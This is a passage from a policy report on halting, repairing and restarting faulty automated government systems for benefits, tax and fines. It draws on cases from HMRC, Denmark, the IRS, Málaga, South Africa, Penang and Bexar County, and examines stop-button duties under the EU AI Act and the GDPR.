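HMRC defended immediate suspension by citing the high share of ineligible claims in the trial. That was a reasonable basis for opening enquiries, but not evidence that payments had to stop at once. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £195 a month. If all the families were that size, giving a month's notice would have cost about £1.8 million in payments to the 9,300 ineligible ones, or 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved. On the same assumption, suspending first withheld about £2.8 million a month from the 14,400 entitled families, although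 HMRC later repaid them.

#### When HMRC could have stopped

A rise in telephone calls was an early sign of the problem. In the week of 15 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 4% of its open enquiries. In the week of 29 September, the figure was 13%. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, but calls per case also rose. If it had paused new suspensions at the end of that week, it would have spared about 14,200 families, many of them eligible.

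HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it kept opening new enquiries until the end of the month. It opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and nearly a quarter of all the suspensions came on or after 20 October. HMRC could have halted new cases immediately and worked out afterwards how to repair the process.

Once HMRC did stop, it recovered fairly quickly. Staff carried out a simpler payroll check on the suspended cases, which led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It also let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. By the end of December it had settled 93% of the cases in which the claimant was eligible. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone procedure probably made the check easier to pass, so a few ineligible people may have kept their benefit.

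The mistakes also delayed savings. In the first year, HMRC saved less than half the £128 million it had expected, partly because it had to put off thousands of cases.

HMRC now gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends their Child Benefit. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, claimants then have a further month before it considers ending the benefit. HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week, each of which gets a second check. By late July it had closed about 650 cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. The figure is provisional, but so far the gentler process has been no worse at finding invalid claims.

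### How many staff a stop needs

HMRC dropped a safeguard because it had too few people who could carry it out. An agency that plans to check decisions by hand during a stop should therefore work out in advance how many staff this would take.

The Netherlands issued about 151,000 traffic fines a week in 2024. If a check takes five minutes and an employee spends 30 hours a week on checking, each employee can check 360 fines a week.

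| Fines to check | Checks per week | Staff needed | Cost per day at €40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fines | 151,000 | About 420 | About €72,000 |
| A suspect 2% | About 3,000 | Eight or nine | About €1,400 |

Checking every fine would take more people than all the staff who handle traffic-fine appeals at the CVOM. An agency could not recruit and train 420 people in a week, but it could probably borrow nine from another department.

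Checking every fine would also cost more than it was worth unless at least one in 45 was wrong. A fault that makes one fine in a thousand wrong does about €3,200 of harm a day, which would not justify a full stop even on its first day. It would justify holding and checking the suspect 2% of fines, if all the wrong fines were in that group. An agency that can stop only the suspect fines can therefore justify acting on much rarer faults.

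This works only if staff can tell which 2% to hold, and they may need to stop everything briefly to find out. Some checks take much longer than five minutes. If each one took 50 minutes, checking the suspect 2% would take about 84 people.

The agency also needs staff to answer telephone calls. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about its 23,794 suspended claims, almost one per claim. In the busiest week it handled 3,205. If each call took 15 minutes, that week's calls would have kept 27 people busy.

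### Denmark's debt collection system

Denmark shut down its automated debt collection in September 2015 and has still not fully recovered. The system, EFI, had been in use for two years. It collected unpaid taxes, fines and other public debts by setting up payment plans, having employers withhold wages and deducting debts from money the state owed the debtor.

#### The legal errors

The tax ministry had asked the government's legal adviser to examine parts of the system. Kammeradvokaten's *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter* (2015) concluded that some of the collection was unlawful. Its findings included the following:

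- According to the system's own records, 3.9% of the claims in it were too old to enforce. The software still deducted such debts from payments due to people, without any check.
- It imposed payment plans without first giving debtors a chance to comment, which in principle made all these decisions invalid.
- It sometimes withheld more of a person's wages than it had announced. In other cases it went on withholding them after she had paid the debt, and refunded the excess later.
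- It charged a fee that had no basis in law when it restarted wage withholding to cover new debts.
- It calculated how much everyone on its register could afford to pay, including people who had never owed anything. This broke data protection law.

Debtors could send a household budget to show that they could not afford the payments. The software could not process these budgets properly, so collection stopped in each case until an employee handled the budget. About 4,000 budgets were waiting, some since June 2014, and staff were handling the newest first.

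The lawyers found hardly any up-to-date documentation of how EFI worked. The tax authority did not fully know what decisions the software was making. Staff had corrected some of the errors by hand, but Kammeradvokaten warned that doing so created a considerable risk of further mistakes. Folketingets Ombudsmand, Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, had also found that the authorities started using part of EFI before they had adequately explained how it would comply with administrative law.

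#### The growth of arrears

Unpaid debts to Danish public authorities totalled 74.2 billion kroner (about €10 billion) at the end of August 2015. According to Statistics Denmark's *Arrears to general government*, they reached 134.9 billion by 2020 and 160.9 billion by 2024. The 2015 figure may not cover exactly the same debts, so the comparison is rough. Growth slowed to about 0.5% in 2024.

The shutdown did not cause all of this increase. Arrears also depend on how many people fall behind with their taxes and fines, and nobody can say how high arrears would have been if EFI had kept running. EFI also failed to prevent losses while it was in use. DKNyt reports that debts of about 1.3 billion kroner expired by accident in 2014, including almost 900 million in unpaid tax. If the government had kept EFI running, it would have continued to collect debts unlawfully and might still have lost money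 as debts expired.

#### Collection now

The Danish government built a new debt collection system called PSRM, while some debts remain in an older one. Gældsstyrelsen's *Årsrapport 2024* (2025), the annual report of the Danish debt collection agency, says the agency collected 15.3 billion kroner in 2024 and wrote off another 13.7 billion. Some of the people whose debts were written off could never have paid, so the amount written off does not measure what the shutdown cost.

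Wage withholding has resumed. In 2024 it covered about 340,000 people in the new system and brought in 3.1 billion kroner. The agency did not begin withholding wages for debts in the older system until autumn 2024, nine years after the shutdown.

The agency made 4.2 million claims collectable in 2024, but at the end of the year it still could not collect another 9.6 million because it doubted their validity or the quality of the data. At that rate it would finish in a little over two years, but it expects to take until 2030, perhaps because the remaining claims are harder to sort out. Gældsstyrelsen (2026) counted about 500,000 residents who owed a total of 108 billion kroner on 30 June 2025.

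The long stop has also harmed debtors. In *Gældsstyrelsens vejledning om muligheder for at afhjælpe udfordringer forbundet med uafklaret gæld* (2025), Folketingets Ombudsmand investigated complaints about "unclarified" debts, which the agency cannot collect and people cannot pay off. Someone who wants to settle an old debt may therefore be unable to do so for years.

Denmark has begun to limit the wait. Under measures described by the tax ministry, Skatteministeriet, the agency has 12 months to clarify certain debts for which people have made payments that it cannot yet process. If it cannot establish by then that it may lawfully collect a debt, it writes the debt off. As with the Italian rule under which a debt lapses if the creditor doesn't answer, the authorities lose the money if they take too long.

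Denmark was right to stop the unlawful collection. A narrower stop would have been better in principle, but staff would have needed to know how the software made its decisions and which debts were valid to isolate the faulty ones.

### The US tax agency's paused notices

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stopped sending certain automated notices because it had not processed people's replies. A taxpayer could answer a demand correctly and still receive the next one because the IRS had not yet processed the answer. Erin Collins heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS. She recalls in the office's *An Overloaded IRS Stops Certain Automated Notices* that she had urged the agency to suspend all automated collection notices until it caught up.

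The IRS suspended taxpayer notices in stages. It announced a first suspension on 27 January 2022 but did not list the letters affected, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS identifies paused taxpayer notices* (2022). On 9 February, it added more than a dozen others, including reminders about unpaid tax and notices to people who seemed not to have filed a return (IRS, 2022). The agency had started that year's filing season with several million unprocessed returns.

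#### Penalties that continued in silence

The pause covered only the follow-up letters. The IRS still sent the first bill for unpaid tax, and the penalty for late payment continued to grow. Tax Notes puts the pause at 22 months. The penalty is normally 0.5% of the unpaid tax each month, so someone with $2,000 of unpaid tax throughout would have owed another $220 in penalties without receiving a reminder.

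In December 2023 the IRS cancelled these penalties for about 4.7 million individuals, businesses and other organisations. IRS (2023) valued the relief at about $1 billion, or $206 per tax return. It covered returns for 2020 and 2021 with assessed tax of less than $100,000. People did not have to apply, and those who had already paid the penalty received a refund or a credit against other tax they owed. The relief did not cover interest, which the law requires the IRS to charge.

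Automatic relief was much fairer than expecting millions of people to ask for it. But if the IRS had frozen the penalty when it stopped sending the reminders, it could have spared them the worry and avoided having to adjust 5 million returns.

#### A gradual restart

The IRS resumed sending the paused notices in January 2024. People who had heard nothing for more than a year first received a special letter listing what they owed, any penalty relief and how they could pay. The IRS warned of more serious steps only in the next letter. It spread the letters over several months so that callers could reach someone, and late-payment penalties did not resume until 1 April.

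The IRS restarted after about two years, whereas Denmark expects its clean-up to take fifteen. One likely reason is that the IRS had paused reminders about bills it had already sent, while the Danish agency had to check whether millions of debts were valid.

### What a continuity plan must contain

An agency needs a separate plan for each thing its software does. HMRC, for example, collects taxes and pays child benefit, so a single instruction to "stop everything" would protect some people and leave others without money. Each plan should settle the following before a fault appears:

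1. **The safe state.** The plan says which notices staff will hold and which payments will continue, and at what amount. It also names the bank or other organisation that can make the payments if the agency's own software cannot.
2. **Penalties and deadlines.** Surcharges and penalties stop on the same day as the letters. If the law does not allow this, the agency asks for the power in advance.
3. **The point at which income is lost.** Staff know on what date the first held notices will expire, and which ones they will check and send first. For Dutch fines, they would have to start well before the end of the fourth month.
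4. **Trained staff.** The plan lists people who can do the checks and the number of cases they can handle in a week. If too few are available, the agency opens fewer cases and keeps the checks. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff a scheme as planned.
5. **Telephone lines.** HMRC's experience suggests allowing for about one call per suspended payment. The people who answer need the authority to restore a payment during the call.
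6. **Records that staff can use without the software.** These include an up-to-date description of each automated decision, and a copy of the current cases showing who owes or receives what, and why.
7. **A way to pay.** People who accept a debt can settle it during the stop, so that they are not left with debts they cannot clear.
8. **The order of the backlog.** Staff deal first with people who have lost income and then with the oldest cases. The Danish practice of taking the newest budgets first left some people waiting for more than a year.
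9. **Measures of harm.** The agency records how long each person goes without money. HMRC could not calculate the average time it took to restore a payment, so it could not tell how well its corrections had worked.
10. **Money for the delay.** The finance ministry agrees in advance to cover late income for a set period, so that a gap in the budget does not become a reason to keep a faulty system running.
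11. **A limit on waiting.** A named manager decides every week whether staff can narrow the stop. If the agency still cannot show after a fixed period, such as 12 months, that a debt is valid, it cancels the debt.

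## Repairing the damage and restarting

After an emergency stop, the agency still has to find everyone the fault affected, cancel their unpaid demands, refund the paid ones, clear their records and undo what other organisations did as a result. It also has to show that the corrected system works before it sends new notices.

Four public bodies faced this task with traffic or parking fines in 2026: the Spanish city of Málaga, South Africa's Road Traffic Infringement Agency (RTIA), the Malaysian state of Penang, and Bexar County in Texas.

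### Finding everyone affected

A look-back is a search through past decisions for everyone affected by a fault. Staff first need to know which rule, device or data feed was wrong, and when the fault began and ended. In the invented case of the vehicle register that missed sales to one group of garages for 20 weeks, staff have to check every fine issued since the link failed for cars those garages had bought. If they searched only from the date of the first complaint, they could miss most of the 2,800 wrongful fines.

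They should then check whether the search is wide enough by examining some fines from just before the supposed start and some for cars sold to other garages. If any of these fines contain the same error, the search is too narrow. The search should also include people who appealed and lost, because the reviewer may have relied on the faulty register.

South Africa's refund covers only one financial year. The RTIA must return R14.2 million collected in Johannesburg and Tshwane in 2025/26 without first properly serving the notices, according to Head Topics' *RTIA to Refund R14.2 Million in Unlawfully Collected AARTO Traffic Fines*, an aggregator's summary of other news reports. The fault is probably much older. The Citizen's *JMPD fines withdrawn* reports that Johannesburg's police cancelled more than nine million earlier fines because they had not sent the notices by registered mail. A police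 spokesman said the budget had been too small. Cornelia van Niekerk, the owner of Fines4U, told TechCentral that similar failures affected millions of fines issued since 2008.

In Penang, staff could not easily separate the wrong fines from the right ones. The Straits Times' *Penang suspends automated number plate recognition in parking enforcement after public backlash* reports that an officer in each of the island council's two number-plate-reading patrol vehicles verified the parking status before the system issued a fine. But the system could not distinguish illegal parking from a brief stop to let out a passenger. The state suspended it in August 2026 and cancelled all the fines it had issued for parking outside a marked bay. Some drivers probably escaped fines they deserved, but that is fairer than asking thousands of people to prove how long they stopped a year earlier.

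In Penang, drivers fined for not paying a parking charge also had to come forward themselves. They could ask for the fine to be cancelled if they had paid within ten minutes of it. The council could have found those who paid through its own app by comparing the time of payment with the time of the fine.

### Cancelling unpaid demands

The first step is to cancel unpaid demands, because they can still grow or lead to a seizure. This can be quick if the software records where and why it issued each one. During floods in December 2026, the Malaysian city of Shah Alam told its parking contractors at 9:32 one morning to stop fining cars in the affected areas. Its system cancelled 324 fines the same day, as *Shah Alam City Council MBSA cancels parking saman issued to flood-affected motorists* (2026) reports. The council cancelled them because it had decided not to penalise flood victims, not because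 the software was faulty.

Málaga took much longer. In June 2026 a regional court annulled the penalties for the city's low-emission zone because they applied only to vehicles registered elsewhere. The city asked the court to clarify the ruling and kept fining drivers until 14 October, almost four months later, according to El Español's *Giro radical en la ZBE de Málaga* (2026). At its average rate, the city would have opened more than 15,000 further cases in that time, and it now has to undo them all.

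The ruling did not settle what would happen to the older fines. El Español's *¿Qué pasa ahora con las más de 46.000 multas de la ZBE* (2026) explains that when a Spanish court annuls a bylaw, fines that have already become final normally remain valid. The city decided to cancel them anyway, including those already in forced collection. Otherwise, drivers who had trusted the city could have had to pay while those who had challenged their fines did not.

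### Automatic refunds and refunds on application

Málaga's finance councillor, Carlos Conde, said the city had opened 49,652 cases and collected 13,600 fines worth about €1.38 million, according to Europa Press's *Málaga devolverá de oficio las sanciones abonadas* (2026). He promised that the city would refund the fines without requiring anyone to appeal.

The refunds are less automatic than this suggests. Sur in English's *Malaga city officially scraps Low Emission Zone* explains that drivers have to fill in a form with the case number, the reason for the refund and the exact amount, and attach proof that they own the bank account. They have four years to apply. The city says the original account may be closed or its holder may have died. That justifies asking for bank details, but the city already knows the case number and the amount.

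The average payment was about €101. The full fine was €200, with a 50% discount for early payment, so nearly everyone who paid must have paid early. These drivers now have to fill in a form, while those who ignored their fines don't have to do anything. By late November the ruling was final, but the city was still waiting for the court's certificate before it could process the refunds.

Madrid requires people to claim refunds of its unlawful low-emission fines, according to Xataka's *El ayuntamiento de Málaga devolverá más de 1,3 millones de euros*. *Penang cancels 29,240 parking compounds issued by ANPR enforcement system* (2026) reports that the state automatically credited people who had paid through its parking app. Those who had paid at a kiosk or elsewhere had to submit documents by 30 September, about seven weeks after the announcement.

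The RTIA plans to publish a notice in the Government Gazette inviting people to claim. Many drivers learned of their fines only from a commercial app, and they seem unlikely to read the Gazette. Stefanie Fick of the Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse (OUTA), a campaign group, thinks that handling claims one by one would be an administrative nightmare. She suggests crediting the money to each driver's identity number and deducting it from future fines. This would be simpler, but the credit would only help drivers who were fined again.

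In early 2025, a Bexar County constable borrowed a camera system from its manufacturer and mailed speeding citations to drivers. A year later, the Texas attorney general found that a constable "lacks authority to employ an automated traffic-enforcement system" for this purpose, according to KSAT's *Bexar County constable loses battle to use controversial camera ticketing system* (2026). County commissioners approved refunds of $11,480 in June 2026, but that week it was still unclear when or how the drivers would get the money, according to KSAT's *Bexar County drivers cited through illegal speed cameras to receive refund* (2026).

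| Place | What was at fault | Fines or cases cancelled | Already paid | How people get their money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Málaga | Law: the bylaw discriminated against outsiders | About 49,700 | 13,600 (27%) | Automatically, once they send bank details |
| South Africa | Procedure: the agency did not serve notices properly | Not reported | R14.2 million | By claiming after a Gazette notice |
| Penang | Software: it could not recognise a brief stop | 27,734 | 6,470 (23%) | Automatically for app users, otherwise by claiming |
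| Bexar County | Law: the constable had no authority | 516 | 57 people (11%) | From the county, by a method not yet announced |

Automatic refunds are easiest to justify when the law was at fault, because every fine was then unlawful and nobody has to examine individual cases. A procedural fault may affect only some drivers, but the RTIA has records of what it sent and collected, so it can work out who was affected more easily than the drivers can.

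#### How many people claim

No claim rate is available yet for any of these cases. American class actions, in which a company settles with thousands of customers at once, provide better evidence. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study by US Federal Trade Commission staff, examined 149 settlements. Where people had to submit a claim, the median claim rate was 9%. The average was 4% when settlements with more people were given more weight.

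People may be more likely to claim back a fine, because they remember paying it and recognise the agency's name. But if 9% of the South African money were claimed, the RTIA would keep about R12.9 million, and even at 50% it would keep R7.1 million. Requiring people to claim their refunds therefore gives an agency a financial reason to publicise the refunds badly.

Penang first expected to refund RM266,160, but H'ng Mooi Lye, who chairs the state's local government committee, later reported refunds of RM203,170, or 24% less. The state had also cancelled about 5% fewer fines than it first announced. Some of the remaining gap may be unclaimed refunds, but the evidence is weak because the first estimate may have been too high.

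An agency should return money the way it was paid wherever that still works, as the US tax agency did when it refunded or credited late-payment penalties without requiring people to apply. It can send everyone else a form with the case number and amount already filled in. The money should go to whoever paid, who may not be the person named on the fine.

### What a refund leaves out

If the driver in the invented case paid the full €609 and the agency refunded only the original fine and the €9 charge, she would get back €209. The refund should also include both surcharges, any bailiff's costs and interest. At 4%, a year's interest on €609 would be about €24.

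In Málaga, the opposition party Vox asked the city to include any interest the law requires when it refunds the fines, according to Europa Press' *Vox critica que la devolución de las multas de la ZBE*. If drivers had paid an average of six months before the refund, 4% interest would cost the city about €28,000, or €2 per driver. Because €2 is too little to be worth a separate claim, the city should add the interest automatically.

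Correcting records can be harder than refunding payments. Texas Public Radio's *Bexar County to pay back tickets issued through unlawful speed-camera system* reports that 31 drivers who paid outright had convictions entered on their driving records. The county asked the state's Department of Public Safety to reverse the convictions but had not received an answer by the time commissioners approved the refunds. Once the convictions are reversed, the county plans to have the citations removed from the records too. Meanwhile, an insurer that checks a driver's record could charge her more because of the conviction.

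The other 26 people had taken driving safety courses or entered programmes that deferred a judgment. A refund does not make up for the time they spent. Commissioner Rebeca Clay-Flores pointed out that someone might also have had to take a day off work because of a citation.

Some South African drivers paid disputed fines because they could not otherwise renew their licences. The country expects to start deducting points from licences in 2027. After that, whenever the RTIA cancels a fine, it will also have to restore the points deducted for it and lift any suspension they caused.

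Other effects cannot be fully reversed. A credit agency can delete the record of a wrongful debt, but the lender that refused someone a mortgage because of it may no longer offer the same terms. A person who lost a benefit may have borrowed money or moved out of their home. Such losses call for compensation, and the government agency should explain in the refund letter how to claim it. It should also check that a lump-sum refund will not count as savings and reduce the person's current benefit.

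### Telling people what happened

The agency should send each person a letter that identifies the demand, explains the fault and states how much she will get back and when. The letter should list the organisations the agency has told about the error, so that she can show it to a bailiff who is still pursuing the demand. The agency should also publish a notice and a telephone number for people the search missed.

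Conde urged Málaga's political parties not to encourage "unnecessary" appeals. That was sensible if the city cancels every case, but a driver with an appeal deadline needs a written promise of cancellation. A letter asking for bank details can also look like fraud, and fraudsters may copy it. Telling people to go to the agency's usual website or office is safer than including a link.

### Testing the corrected system

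The right test before restarting depends on what went wrong. In Málaga the fault was in the bylaw, so checking the cameras would not show that fines could resume. The city expects writing a new bylaw to take at least a year. According to Sur in English's *Malaga city council suspends Low Emission Zone fines following court ruling*, future fines will have to apply to local drivers as well.

In South Africa, the test should check whether the agency can prove that it served each notice. Mawson (2026), in *RTIA presses ahead with tech-driven AARTO rollout*, reports that the RTIA is investing in tools such as email tracking. The software should also block the next letter and any payment until there is proof that the first notice arrived. The system expanded to 62 municipalities in July 2026, before the agency had repaid the drivers. OUTA is challenging the expansion in court because the independent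 appeals tribunal does not yet exist.

#### Replaying old cases

When the fault is in the software, staff can begin by testing the corrected version on old cases. These should include every case that a reviewer or court overturned because of the fault, along with ordinary and unusual cases. People have to decide the correct result for each case beforehand, from the law and the evidence. If they used the old software's results instead, a new version that repeated the old mistakes would pass.

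Staff should then compare the old and new results in every case and explain each difference. This comparison would have exposed the doubled fines in Colorado Springs before any driver received one.

The council cannot test every change on old records. Penang is considering a ten-minute grace period or several scans of each car before the system issues a fine. If the patrol vehicles passed most cars only once, the records have no second scan for those cars. The council would have to send the vehicles out again without issuing fines, and have officers watch what the drivers did.

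#### Running without sending notices

In this second test, the corrected system processes new cases as usual, but the gate releases nothing. Staff check a random sample against outside evidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of finding no errors in n checks, at 5% gives the highest error rate p that is still plausible after a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 checks find no errors, staff can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, 300 checks would find no errors less than one time in 20.

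One percent may still be too much. At 21,500 fines a day, it would allow 215 wrongful ones. Ruling out a lower rate takes many more checks:

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

At five minutes a check, eight or nine people could do the 2,995 checks in about a week. Most agencies could not do the checks in the last row by hand and would have to rely on automatic comparisons.

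A random sample can also miss the original fault. The broken link to the garages caused about 20 wrongful fines a day out of 21,500, so 300 random checks would have only a 24% chance of including any of them. Staff should check all the fines for cars that those garages bought, which would give them 300 relevant cases in about 15 days.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss one in five, 300 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 1.25%. If staff find an error and correct the software, they need a new sample, because checking the same 300 cases again would show only that those cases now come out right.

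### Restarting in stages

HMRC restarted its child benefit checks with 50 cases a week. A Dutch fines agency recovering from a full stop could use larger steps, such as these:

| Stage | Notices sent | What has to happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old cases | None | Staff get the right result in every overturned case and can explain all other changes |
| Two weeks without sending | None | Staff find no repeat of the original fault and fewer than four other errors in 1,000 checks |
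| First release, two weeks | 1%, or about 215 a day | The same limits hold, and complaints stay at their normal rate |
| Second release, two weeks | 10%, or about 2,150 a day | The same limits hold, and appeals from the first release look normal |
| Full service | All | Staff continue random checks |

The agency should choose the first 1% of notices at random from all roads and cameras, so that they resemble the rest. The other notices stay in the queue with their deadlines frozen. The six weeks fit within the Dutch four-month limit for sending a fine, unless the stop has used up most of it. In that case, staff would have to check the oldest notices by hand.

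The agency has to set the error limit before the restart, when nobody is yet under pressure to excuse a bad result. In the table, a fourth error in 1,000 checks triggers a new stop. This limit will stop a sound system with a true error rate of 0.1% about 2% of the time. It will stop a faulty system about 73% of the time if the true rate is 0.5%, and about 99% of the time if it is 1%. A single repeat of the original fault should stop the system immediately, because it shows that the repair has failed.

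The two people who approve the restart should sign a record of the software version, the tests, the errors found and any faults that remain. Such a record also matters before a first launch, as the case of Bexar County shows. The manufacturer supplied the equipment for free, so the county's commissioners never had occasion to ask whether it was legal. The chief of the county's civil division told them that an attorney general's opinion had already dealt with the issue elsewhere in Texas. When Clay-Flores asked how the constable had come to use the cameras, nobody at the meeting could tell her.

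The public needs to know exactly what is restarting. In November 2026, H'ng told Penang's assembly that the councils would relaunch the number-plate system, and a newspaper took this to mean that the fines would return. *Penang state government says it has no plans to resume* (2026) reports that he corrected this reading, saying the state might use the system to collect parking data but had no plans to use it for enforcement. He promised a public announcement before the vehicles went out again for any purpose.

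## What the law requires

Robodebt continued until the government conceded a court case, and DEWR took ten months to decide on a pause. A law requiring an emergency stop might have shortened both delays. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to such a law, but as of December 2026 its duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply, and they will never apply to most of the software that issues fines and tax demands. Data protection law and ordinary administrative law cover more systems but mainly protect one person at a time.

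### The stop button in the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it or has it developed under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. A benefits agency that buys software is normally a deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to disregard or reverse a result in a particular case, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. A provider could claim to comply if its software shuts down without losing data, even if claimants receive no money while it is off.

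Article 26 requires the deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the agency has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

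The words "reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold, so an agency cannot wait for proof. Under a rule like this, DEWR would have found it hard to keep cancelling payments after its lawyers' first warning. But suspending the use of a system does not withdraw a bailiff's instructions or freeze a surcharge, and Article 26 does not mention demands the agency has already sent.

An agency can also become a provider without intending to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If a municipality bought a general-purpose AI model and set it to decide benefit claims, the municipality would have to make sure the system had an emergency stop.

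#### When the duties start

High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and according to the National Law Review the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that the substantive obligations have otherwise stayed the same. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits, the dates are now as follows:

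| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older, with a significant change to its design on or after that date | From the change |
| Older and unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

An auditor cannot yet report a missing stop button as a breach of the AI Act. She can ask when the agency expects to replace or redesign the system, because either change may bring the compliance deadline forward by more than two years.

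Enforcement against public bodies may also be weak. The Act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, but this does not let them halt the system themselves.

### Why fixed rules fall outside the Act

The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce a result. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes systems that carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people. The Commission accordingly says in its draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system is covered.

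Robodebt's rule would be excluded, because people wrote the averaging formula and the software did not infer it. Legislators made this exclusion because they wanted to regulate software whose behaviour people cannot fully specify in advance, rather than all software. But the kind of program that calculated a wrongful debt makes no difference to the person who has it.

In the explanatory memorandum to their draft bill, *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the Dutch members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann report that 14 ministries identified 273 algorithms with a significant impact, of which only 13 (just under 5%) qualified as high-risk AI. They attribute the low number to the exclusion of human-written rules. The other 260 may not all use fixed rules, since some could be AI systems used for purposes that the Act doesn't list. But an earlier paper, the Dutch government's *Reflectiedocument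 algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, also reports that public bodies mostly use rule-based algorithms.

An agency shouldn't assume that a system is exempt because its staff call it "rule-based". The 2026 amendment lists expert and knowledge-based systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have supplied, as a type of AI system. A program that multiplies a fine by 1.5 is clearly outside the Act, but one that assesses a claim by drawing conclusions from hundreds of interacting rules may be inside it. The agency should record why it classed each system as inside or outside the Act.

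### Whether the Act covers fines, taxes and benefits

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to an AI system only if the Act lists the system's purpose or treats the system as part of a regulated product. The Commission has interpreted the list in draft guidelines, but these are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The AI Act Service Desk took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

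| Software | Is it AI under the Act? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that measures speed and applies a fixed limit | Probably not | No |
| Camera with a learned model that detects phones | Yes | Probably not |
| Program that adds surcharges | No | No |
| Learned model that selects tax returns or proposes tax demands | Yes | Probably not |
| Learned model used to decide or reclaim essential benefits | Yes | Yes |
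| Fixed formula used to reclaim benefits | Usually not | No, if it is not AI |

The Act's entries on law enforcement are the closest match for a phone-detecting camera. They cover tools such as lie detectors, software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, and software that assesses a person's risk of offending. Picking out photographs of drivers holding phones does not clearly match any of these. Either way, the Act would not help the Dutch driver whose car sale never reached the register, because the error is in the register.

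The Act's list of essential services does not include tax demands. Its recitals also say that systems specifically intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings do not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. Leonardo Parona reaches the same result on different grounds in his analysis of EU law for *Case 5* (Zußner, Wang and others, 2026), part of a comparison in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* that covers eleven jurisdictions. He argues that a tax-fraud algorithm benefits from the Act's exception for detecting financial fraud.

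That argument gives only weak support for its conclusion. In the wording reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the exception is part of the entry on credit scores. The separate entry on systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits has no such exception.

The difference matters most for people on benefits. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares the answers from all the jurisdictions and applies the fraud exception to software that flags unemployment claims. If she is right, much benefit-fraud software would need no stop button. She also suggests that such software could be exempt as a merely preparatory tool, but that exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, as fraud models normally do. It would be quite risky for an agency to rely on either exception to avoid building a stop.

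According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines say that human involvement, such as adding a reviewer, does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by AI. Benefit debts and tax demands have legal effects.

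Public bodies can make fully automated decisions if a law authorises them and protects people's rights. Dutch law allows those that a public task requires, provided they do not rely on profiling. The GDPR itself guarantees people the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision when it rests on a contract or on consent. If the decision rests on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards, so officials need to check the national statute.

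Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to be able to oversee a high-risk system, and the GDPR permits automated decisions under the conditions above. De Bellis writes that the AI Act makes fully automated decisions unlawful, which goes further than either text.

An agency can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a company's credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a computer-generated fraud score that an official routinely accepts.

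Since 2019, Italy's Council of State has held that an official must be able to check, confirm or reject an automated decision. This rule builds on Article 22 of the GDPR but is broader. One scholar cited by De Bellis thinks it expands the GDPR's protection considerably, because it leaves less room for the exceptions.

The CJIB could argue that Article 22 does not cover the Dutch surcharge, because the statute itself imposes it and there is no decision to review. The rules on prosecution data may also apply instead of Article 22, just as they may replace the right to restrict contested data under Article 18. Even when a person clearly has a right to human review, Article 22 does not suspend the demand during that review or stop the software from making the same mistake about somebody else.

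### Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the widest definition of an automated system, covering any technology that assists or replaces a federal official's judgement, including fixed rules. Departments must first assess a system's impact on a scale from one to four. At levels three and four, a person must make the final decision, and the department needs a contingency plan or backup system in case the software becomes unavailable. The directive also requires monitoring for unintended results. It doesn't expressly require a stop control, but a department that is prepared to work without its software loses one of the main excuses for keeping a faulty system running.

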